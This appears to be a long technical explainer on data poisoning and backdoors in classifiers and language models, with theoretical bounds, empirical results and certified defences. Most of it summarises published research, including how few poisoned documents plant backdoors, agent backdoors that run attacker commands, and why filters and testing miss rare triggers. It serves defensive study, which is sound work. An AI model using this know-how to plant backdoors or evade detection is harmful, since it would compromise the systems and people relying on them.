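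This reasoning has a gap, because the learner might infer the target coin's bias from the other nine. Chornomaz and colleagues close it by drawing each coin's bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner. They also find that a single fixed distribution can force an error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes, so an operator can't count on avoiding this limit by collecting more data from the same source.

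### Choosing a model at random

Subsampling works for a coin because changing one or two tosses rarely changes the majority. With most training methods, however, a few well-chosen examples in a small subsample might change the model a great deal. Chornomaz and colleagues instead use the exponential mechanism, which could select any model but is more likely to select one with fewer errors.

Suppose the operator fixes a list of M candidate classifiers before anyone looks at the data. The learner picks classifier h with probability proportional to exp(−t·r′(h)), where r′(h) is its error rate on the poisoned file and t = √(ln M/η). For 1,000 candidates and η = 0.1%, t is about 83. A candidate whose error rate is one percentage point higher than another's is then 0.44 times as likely to be picked.

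On average, the picked classifier's error rate on the file exceeds the lowest on the list by at most (ln M)/t, which is 8.3 percentage points here. Ten changed examples move each error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so they can change the probability of picking any given classifier by a factor of at most exp(2tη), or 1.18. The probability of picking a classifier that errs on the target grows by at most the same factor.

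These figures give the operator a usable guarantee. Suppose the best candidate has a true error of 2%. The random choice adds at most 8.3 points on average, and sampling adds at most √(ln M/(2n)), or 1.9 points. The expected error on clean data is therefore at most 2% + 8.3% + 1.9% = 12.2%, and a targeted attack can raise it to at most 14.4%. The random choice accounts for most of this bound, and it may add that much error even if nobody attacks. But if the learner instead picked the classifier with the fewest training errors, an attacker who changed ten labels could decide which of several nearly tied classifiers was picked, and could make it one that errs on the target.

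The exponential mechanism comes from differential privacy, a standard under which changing one person's record must barely alter the probability of any output, so that the output reveals little about that person. Resisting poisoning requires the same stability when many records change at once. In the example, changing one record alters each probability by a factor of at most 1.017, and changing ten alters it by at most 1.18. An ordinary privacy guarantee may be far too weak for that. If it allows a factor of 2.7 for one record, changing ten could multiply a probability by about 22,000.

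Most classes contain infinitely many models, so the learner first builds a finite list. It takes a random subsample of about √(d/(4η)) examples from one half of the file and keeps one model for each way that the class can label them. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the subsample has 50 examples, with about a 5% chance that any of them is poisoned. The exponential mechanism then chooses from the list using the other half. This proves that the rate is achievable, but the list could have up to about 2 × 10¹¹ models, so the procedure is impractical to run as written.

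### When the attacker sees the random seed

Random subsampling, as in Blanc and Valiant's construction, protects the learner only while the seed is secret. Chornomaz and colleagues give a method of randomising that protects the learner even if the attacker sees the seed before poisoning the data.

For each input, the new learner calculates the probability q that the original randomised learner would predict "unsafe". It compares q with a single random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and predicts "unsafe" if u is at most q. Suppose a target is safe, q is 30% on the clean file, and the attacker can raise it to 35% at most. If u is below 30%, the learner errs without any attack. If u is between 30% and 35%, the attack succeeds. If u is above 35%, the attacker can't succeed even though it knows u. The learner's error is therefore 35%, the same as if u were secret.

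This works because the data distribution and the target do not depend on u. An attacker who chose its target after seeing u would pick an input where q is just on the other side of u. An operator who publishes a seed should therefore not rely on this result against attackers who choose targets afterwards. Calculating q may also require running the original learner many times.

### How large the rates are

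The table compares the rates for d = 10, with every unspecified constant set to 1 and logarithmic factors omitted. For the operator's 10,000 training examples, the three budgets are 1, 10 and 100 changed examples.

| Attack and setting | Rate | η = 0.01% | η = 0.1% | η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.01% |
| Untargeted, nasty noise | 2η | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
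| Targeted, realisable | dη | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Targeted, agnostic, randomised learner | √(dη) | 3.2% | 10% | 32% |

The last row gives excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best model in the class. It scales with the square root of the attacker's budget, so reducing the budget by a factor of 100 reduces the excess error only by a factor of ten.

The table is useful for comparing settings, but the proved constants leave a wide range around the targeted rates. At η = 0.1% and d = 10, the general theorems for the realisable case put the worst-case error between 0.03% and 42%. For the agnostic case, the lower limit is √(dη)/36, or 0.28%, and it requires about 39,000 examples. The upper limit is 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), or about 2,000%, which guarantees nothing. For the same d, it falls below 100% only when the attacker controls less than about one example in 2.3 million. The earlier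 calculation for 1,000 candidates gave a much better guarantee because it used a short list and the exact steps of the proof.

These rates do not cover an attacker who also alters the input when the model is in use. Attackers who must keep every label correct also need separate analysis.

### What the rates imply for neural networks

For a large neural network with a VC dimension of a million, dη reaches 1 when the attacker controls one example in a million. Both targeted rates are then 100%, so the upper bounds give no guarantee. The lower bounds concern the worst distribution for the class, with about d separate kinds of input whose labels are unrelated, so they do not show that an attacker can make a given network fail on any chosen request. Ordinary requests are much more regular, and a network that has learned from similar requests may still classify a rare one correctly even after an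 attacker has relabelled the few training examples of it.

Some of the arguments apply to a network regardless of its VC dimension. The lock-picking example limits every learner, provided that both labels are plausible and nothing else in the data settles the question. The coin argument does too, if labellers are split almost evenly on some kind of request. It is more useful for the operator to look for rare or disputed kinds of request, and count the training examples that determine how the classifier treats them, than to estimate d. If there are only ten such examples for one kind of request, an attacker who can make ten changes may be able to decide how the classifier treats it. This is a heuristic, since no theorem here turns that count into an error bound for a network.

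Chornomaz and colleagues' guarantee for randomised learners depends on how little the probability of each prediction changes when the training data change. Networks are usually trained with random starting weights and a random order of examples, but this does not make them learners of this kind. If a thousand training runs with different seeds all give the same wrong answer after poisoning, the randomness has provided no protection.

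The experimental evidence from this line of work is limited. Gao and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two types of neural network on real datasets, and found that methods with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that models which partly memorise their training data are easier to mislead about a single input. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways of discouraging memorisation, did not help. These experiments date from 2021, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

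## Testing for poisoning that average error does not show

The theorems on targeted poisoning guarantee almost nothing for a large neural network, so an operator who suspects poisoning has to test the trained model. A clean held-out sample gives a valid bound on average error, however badly an attacker poisoned the training data. But a model with a low average error can still contain a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

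### What a clean sample still guarantees

The operator's 3.22% limit holds whichever classifier the poisoned training produced, so the operator doesn't need to know the poisoning budget for the training data. But the classifier must not depend on the held-out file, even if the file's labels are correct. Suppose an attacker copies the file without altering it and adds all 10,000 requests, correctly labelled, to the training data. A classifier that memorised them could make no errors on the file and do badly on everything else. Line 1 of the derivation then fails, because the classifier depends on the file. The operator can rule this out by drawing the held-out sample after training has ended.

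The bound also covers errors caused by backdoors, which add to the true error in proportion to how often their triggers occur in the traffic. Suppose a certain phrase makes the classifier pass any unsafe request that contains it, and one request in a million is unsafe and contains the phrase. Those failures add 0.0001 percentage points to the true error.

### How many random tests a rare trigger needs

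The earlier bound for a classifier with no errors on its held-out sample also applies here. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most ln 20/n, or about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the operator needs the same number of random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance. If the backdoor works only half the time, the operator needs about 6 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing it work, and somebody has to judge whether each decision was right.

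An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request they send. If these requests make up 1% of traffic after deployment, the limit on average error rises only to 0.99 × 3.22% + 1% = 4.19%, but all of the attacker's unsafe requests may get through. A trigger can also be rare overall but common for one customer. A company that sends one in every 10,000 requests might include its name in all of them. A backdoor triggered by that name could make every decision about the company's requests wrong while adding at most 0.01 percentage points to the average error.

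An operator can test a suspected trigger phrase with only 300 unsafe requests. If the classifier flags all of them with the phrase added, the failure rate on such requests is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. To give the same guarantee for 1,000 candidate phrases at once, a union bound requires about 990 requests per phrase. The operator cannot test every possible trigger, because there are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and a trigger can also be a writing style or a topic. The operator should also look for phrases that recur among the 200 known errors, although this will find only triggers that are fairly common in the traffic.

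### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Before 2025, experiments on poisoning language model pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds, which gave 72 models.

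Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a fixed trigger string and ended in random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote for 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

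The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about equally well even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

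Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway checkpoint and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many of them in the same training batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model then took fewer learning steps on poisoned data.

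The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. In all three cases, the trigger needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time. They also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. According to the equation they fitted to those results, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other equations would fit the results about as well.

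The Llama experiment is weaker evidence than the pretraining runs. Its training data always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests, so the additional clean data consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment therefore does not show whether many more refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues list other limitations. They planted only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more data. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. Their largest model was small by current standards.

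### Why the poisoned fraction is misleading

An attacker who controls only 0.001% of a corpus could still do considerable harm. In a corpus of a billion documents, that share is 10,000 documents, 40 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. To keep the attacker below 250 documents, an operator would have to limit the share to less than 0.000025%, and to half that if the corpus were twice as large.

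The fraction of training data that is poisoned matters when clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. In the lock-picking example, the attacker had to match the number of correctly labelled questions, so more clean data meant more work. But if the trigger is a string that nobody else uses, the attacker wrote every training example that contains it, however many clean documents are added. This probably explains much of the result. A trigger made of common words should be harder to plant, because the model would learn from clean documents what normally follows those words.

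The rates for targeted poisoning, such as dη, are consistent with this because they concern a target drawn at random from ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. The rate can therefore shrink towards zero as the corpus grows while the backdoor remains just as effective.

### Backdoors with more harmful behaviour

Work from 2026 supports counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make an agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model secretly call a tool. An agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when poison made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The poisoned share was not consistently related to success, but the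 amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

In those runs, when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. An attacker who adds too much poison to a small dataset therefore risks a backdoor that ordinary tests will reveal.

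*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that making a model write gibberish is much easier than making it steal data, so 250 documents may not be enough for theft. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine.

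One trigger was a company name in ordinary file paths. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with this trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The other trigger was a rare string, and the largest model issued the command at least once on 10.5% of prompts containing it. This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but the rate per attempt may be far lower, possibly only 0.3% for the rare string. An operator who tried each suspicious prompt once could easily miss the poisoning.

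At a poison rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, and their effect was much stronger. Hu and colleagues did not keep the ratio of data to model size constant, so we cannot tell from their runs whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same as both grow.

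| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Succeeded at all four model sizes |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Switch to German | 50–90 | Over 80% success |
| *SilentCall*, fine-tuning | Secret tool call | About 1,000 | Often at least 90% success |
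| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | Attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, within 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare string | Attacker's command | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts, within 32 attempts |

Model size doesn't reliably predict vulnerability either. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers backdoors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that cause misclassification, the kind that most concerns the operator, worked on nearly every model, including the largest. They succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, yet that model was the most vulnerable to a backdoor that stops it refusing requests, so the operator can't assume that a result for one model or behaviour holds for another.

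### How poison lowers overall quality

Large amounts of poison also make a model worse on ordinary inputs, and a clean held-out sample can measure that damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how the damage grows with the poisoned share of the tokens, ε. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with and without poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The poison was either random bytes or French text in place of English. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, with a non-integer exponent a that varied with model size and training time.

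That exponent is surprising because a should be 2 for smooth models. Take a model with one parameter, θ, whose loss is θ²/2 on clean data and (θ − 1)²/2 on poisoned data. Training on a mixture with a fraction ε of poisoned data minimises (1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2. The minimum is at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε²/2. The poison moves the parameter in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and the clean minimum is curved in every direction. Under those conditions, a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage.

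Heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples have very large values, can produce other exponents. Suppose a training method limits the influence of extreme values by clipping them at a level τ:

1. Clipping loses the information above τ. This shifts the learned parameters by an amount of order τ^(−β), where β is smaller when the tail is heavier.
2. Poisoned examples can be as extreme as the clipping allows, so they shift the parameters by about ετ^γ, for some positive γ.
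3. The two shifts are of the same order when τ is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and each is then of order ε^(β/(β+γ)).
4. The clean loss grows with the square of the shift, so a = 2β/(β + γ).

If β and γ are both 1, then a is 1, and cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage only to a tenth. As the tail gets lighter, β grows and a returns to 2.

Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified regression model exactly and found that the exponent a depends on the amount of data per parameter. When the probability of a value above t is t⁻², a is 1 if there is plenty of data for every parameter, since clean examples dilute the poison. With only a few examples per parameter, one poisoned example can dominate an estimate, and a falls to 0.5. As with a rare trigger, poison has more effect when clean data is scarce.

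Applying this to language models requires further assumptions. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time acts like clipping, and their measurements on one small model are consistent with the heavy tail this requires. They did not establish the link for large models, and they warn that the power law may not hold for very small ε.

Under the law, a backdoor is unlikely to lower quality enough to be noticed. At the 0.00016% poison rate of Souly and colleagues' largest model, with C = 1 and a = 0.5, perplexity on clean text would rise by only 0.13%. With a = 1 it would rise by 0.00016%. The value of C is only illustrative, but Hu and colleagues also found no drop in average benchmark scores at a much higher poison rate. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one.

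### Whether a backdoor can be impossible to find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that no efficient test can detect, assuming certain standard cryptographic problems are hard. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoned labels cannot create such a backdoor. The two results are compatible because they assume attackers with different access.

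Kaneko describes two of the 2022 constructions. In one, the attacker modifies the model so that it misbehaves when the input carries a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester who can only query the model has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. In the other, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used to train a simple type of network, and even a tester who inspects the weights cannot detect the tampering. Both attackers have control over the model or its training that someone who posts poisoned web pages lacks.

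Kaneko's argument concerns an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples:

1. The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and labels m training examples according to it.
2. Training on these examples produces a model that misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, with few errors.
3. Training has therefore learned the rule from m labelled examples. A defender who has m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn it too.
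4. If the rule were too hard for any efficient method to learn, training could not have learned it either, and the backdoor would fail on new triggers.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the sequence, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples of the harder rule but had not learned to recognise new triggers.

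For an operator, the most important assumption is that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. If one request in a million contains the trigger, collecting 250 examples by random sampling would take about 250 million requests. A defender who has labelled examples also already knows that the backdoor exists, and Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting a backdoor. The result is more useful after an incident, when the operator has caught some triggered requests and wants to block similar ones.

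The argument also requires that the defender has the model's weights and knows the training procedure. It does not cover an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs themselves against a secret key. The defender's procedure is efficient in theory, but repeating the attacker's training could mean rerunning a pretraining run that takes a lot of compute.

An operator who trains a classifier with their own code on outside data is closer to Kaneko's setting. An operator who downloads a finished model, or pays a contractor to train one, also has to consider the 2022 constructions, which even a perfect inspection of the training data would not protect against.

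### What detection and removal methods catch

Trigger inversion is a detection method that searches for inputs that make a model produce a suspected output. Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing trigger inversion method, to find likely triggers for backdoors that required several strings to be present together, and then trained a defender on the model's responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than one who had the true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact response that the backdoor was meant to produce, which an operator may not know.

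Filtering the training data helps only if it removes nearly all the poison. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, and 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues add that their most effective documents read like ordinary technical prose, so a filter that looks for strange strings or chat transcripts would find little.

The evidence that further training removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, while fine-tuning the Llama model on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated its backdoor. They also trained models to answer German questions in English, which opposes the planted behaviour. Training on at least 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However,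 choosing examples that oppose a backdoor requires knowing what it does.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, clean training did not remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions, so testing only the pretrained model would have understated the backdoor's later success rate. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues' own small tests found the opposite. The experiments used different models, poison and clean data, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

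Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because the attack must end in a harmful command whatever the trigger was. They did not test this defence. Certificates, which limit how far a given amount of poison can change a prediction, also work without anyone finding the trigger. Similarly, the operator could compare the classifier's decisions on live traffic with those of a second classifier trained on data from other sources, and review the requests on which they disagree. The second classifier might share the backdoor if the same attacker reached both sources. If it does not share the backdoor, an attacker who uses the trigger often enough to do much harm also produces many disagreements.

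## Getting predictions that a given amount of poison cannot change

A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction would have stayed the same under any change to the training data within a stated limit. If a prediction has a certificate of 55 examples and the attacker added no more than 55, training on clean data would have produced the same prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make errors.

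### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The most popular way to get certificates is the kind of vote behind Hanneke and colleagues' upper bound, among models trained on separate parts of the data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. Calculate a hash of each training example, here a number that depends only on the example's own content, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
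2. Train one model on each part. Fix the random seed and sort the examples first, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

Adding or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. That vote can move from the winner to its closest rival, which narrows the gap by two. The certificate is therefore half the gap, rounded down. If the rival would win a tie, the certificate is half of one less than the gap, rounded down.

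Suppose the operator uses a hash function to divide its 10,000 training examples among 250 models, about 40 each, and the models vote 180 to 70 to flag a request as unsafe. Changing 55 votes would produce a tie at 125. The prediction is therefore certified against 55 added or removed examples if "unsafe" wins ties, and 54 otherwise. Altering an example counts as two changes, because its hash changes and it may move from one model's training set to another's, so a certificate of 55 covers only 27 altered examples. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, the seeds and all the data, because the calculation already assumes that every change flips a vote.

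*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data. The operator has to count the votes on each live request in the form it arrives, including any trigger, because a certificate for the request without the trigger does not apply to the version with it.

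Researchers summarise performance over many inputs with certified accuracy, which *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated budget. The operator can apply the held-out bound to this measure. Suppose that the vote is wrong or has a certificate below 50 on 2,000 of the 10,000 held-out requests. With 95% confidence, the same is true of at most 21.22% of all requests. On the rest, the ensemble is right and 50 additions or removals cannot change its answer, even if the attacker prepares a different attack for each request. An attacker who can choose the request will look for one among the 21%.

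These certificates cover changes to the file at hand, which may already contain poison. If it contains up to 25 poisoned examples, the operator needs certificates that hold for 50 changes to cover every attack of that size on the clean file, because it can take up to 25 changes to get back to the clean file and 25 more to reach another poisoned version.

### The price of a larger certificate

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2. Tolerating the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor attack therefore takes at least 500 separately trained models that all agree, or 501 if the rival answer wins ties. If the training data of their largest model were split evenly among 500 models, each would get 520 million tokens, which suits a model with 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Running 500 of these takes about as much compute as running the original,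 but a vote among such small models would be a poor substitute for it. Training 500 full-sized models on 520 million tokens each would multiply the compute needed for every answer by 500 and leave each model with far too little data.

Levine and Feizi's experiments show how much the size of the parts matters. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they trained 3,000 models on about 20 images each. The average model was right only 49.5% of the time, but the vote was right on 93.4% of test images, and at least half of the images had a correct prediction with a certificate of 509. CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, is harder:

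- With 50 models, the vote was 70.2% accurate and the median certificate was 9.
- With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate to 5, because the weaker models disagreed more.
- With 1,000 models, accuracy was 44.5%, so fewer than half of the images had a correct prediction to certify.

An ordinary network trained on all 50,000 photographs typically gets more than 90% right.

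The attacker's budget limits how much data each model can be trained on. If the attacker controls a fixed fraction η of n examples, the number of models k must be at least 2ηn, so each model gets at most 1/(2η) examples. This limit is 50 examples at η = 1% and 500 at η = 0.1%, regardless of the size of the dataset, so collecting more data adds models but doesn't improve any of them. If the attacker controls a fixed number of examples, more data improves each model.

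Certificates become much larger if the attacker can change only labels. In a second version of the method, every model learns from all the images without their labels, then from the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models were 89.0% accurate, with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. This version suits an operator who buys labels from a contractor and trusts the source of the requests. It offers no guarantee if outsiders can also add requests to the training data.

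Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models. A poisoned example can then affect several votes, but some of those may already be against the winning answer, so the attacker gains less by changing them. Another refinement holds a run-off, in which every model chooses between the two leading answers.

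Better voting may bring little further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner available is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

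### Random subsets and added noise

Bagging trains each model on a random subset of the data, and its guarantee uses the probability that such a model makes a given prediction instead of a count of votes. Suppose each model trains on 100 examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the operator's 10,000, and 80% of all such models would flag a certain request. An attacker who replaces m examples affects only the models whose subset contains at least one of them, a share of 1 − (1 − m/10,000)¹⁰⁰. At m = 35 this share is 29.6%, so at least 50.4% of models would still flag the request. At m = 36 the guaranteed minimum drops to 49.7%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

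The operator has to estimate the 80% by training many models, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. It also requires that the attacker cannot predict or influence the random draws.

If an attacker can only alter examples slightly, random noise can hide the alterations. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine noise with random subsets. An f-divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. One example is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. With Gaussian noise, the calculation goes as follows:

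1. Let each altered example move by at most a distance ε, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise.
2. For a subset with s altered examples, the total variation distance between the noisy original and the noisy altered version is at most 2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Average this over s, using the probability that a random subset contains s altered examples. No answer's probability can change by more than the average.

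For 100 altered examples in the operator's file and ε = σ, the average is 28.8 percentage points, so an 80% majority survives. Without noise, the average would be 63.4 points. The noise raises the tolerance from 35 examples to at least 100, if the majority stays at 80% despite the noise and the attacker doesn't change the labels. If the attacker can also move the request by ε, as a backdoor trigger might, the average rises to about 50 points and the certificate fails. Distances of this kind also suit image pixels better than the words of a request.

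Rose and Oprea tested the method on images. It kept more than 45% certified accuracy against backdoors when distinguishing ones from sevens with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without subsampling gave no useful certificates beyond 0.5%. However, the benefit of noise shrank quickly as the attacker's allowed distance grew. On MNIST, doubling that distance from 1 to 2 left the certificates almost the same as those from plain bagging. Noise on the labels helped only in two-class tasks. The method covers attacks that replace examples but not those that add or remove them, and it required 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

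### Private training

Differentially private training limits each example's influence on an update and adds random noise to the result. If changing one record can change the probability of a prediction by a factor of at most exp(ε), changing R records can change it by a factor of at most exp(Rε).

Suppose 80% of training runs would produce a classifier that flags the request. Changing R training records can raise the other 20% to at most 20% × exp(Rε), which stays below half as long as Rε is below ln 2.5, or about 0.92. The certificate therefore covers nine changed records when ε = 0.1, but none when ε = 1, a value many would consider good privacy.

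The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, also allows a small probability that the factor does not hold, which complicates the calculation for several records. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole trade-off between the factor and the failure probability, and reports higher certified accuracy than earlier accounting did. Its comparison includes a corrected version of an earlier calculation, so certificates based on the original are worth rechecking.

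A certificate from differentially private training describes the distribution of predictions across training runs. An operator who trains a single classifier doesn't know whether 80% or 55% of runs would have agreed with its prediction, and would have to train many times to estimate that share. The noise added during private training also usually lowers accuracy.

### Tracing every possible training run

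*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) leaves the training method unchanged and calculates which parameters it could have reached. For example, a model might have one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100 examples, each contributing a gradient between −1 and 1. One altered example can change the average gradient by at most 0.02, which changes the parameter by at most 0.002 in that step. The parameter therefore lies in a narrow interval. The gradients of the clean examples depend on the parameter, so in the next step they also lie in intervals, and the range of possible parameters widens again. After the last step, the method checks whether every parameter in the final interval gives the same prediction.

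Interval arithmetic never certifies a prediction that poison within the budget could change, but it fails to certify many that are safe. It takes the worst value of each quantity separately, even when those values cannot occur together. For example, if θ lies between 0 and 1, then θ − θ is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up with every training step and layer.

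Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the whole of training as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker altered it, equations describe every gradient step, and the solver maximises the final model's test error. If the solver finishes, it has found the worst possible attack, which gives an exact certificate. If it runs out of time, the best upper limit it has found on the test error is still valid.

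The method works only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker flipped at most five labels. Existing interval methods, though, certified 0% accuracy on all of these tasks. On a diabetes dataset, the solver also found an attack that a human might not have looked for. Shifting 50 of 320 training labels by up to 0.5 made the training loss oscillate, so the model never settled.

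Both approaches assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples, so their certificates apply to one random seed. The approaches are most useful for a small model whose training the operator cannot change. The exact method can also show how loose the interval method is.

### Predictions guaranteed to be correct

A classifier that calls every request safe has an unlimited certificate, because no training data can change its answer, even when that answer is wrong. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) therefore describe a learner that gives each prediction with a poisoning budget within which the prediction is guaranteed to be correct. If that budget is too small for the operator's purpose, the learner in effect abstains.

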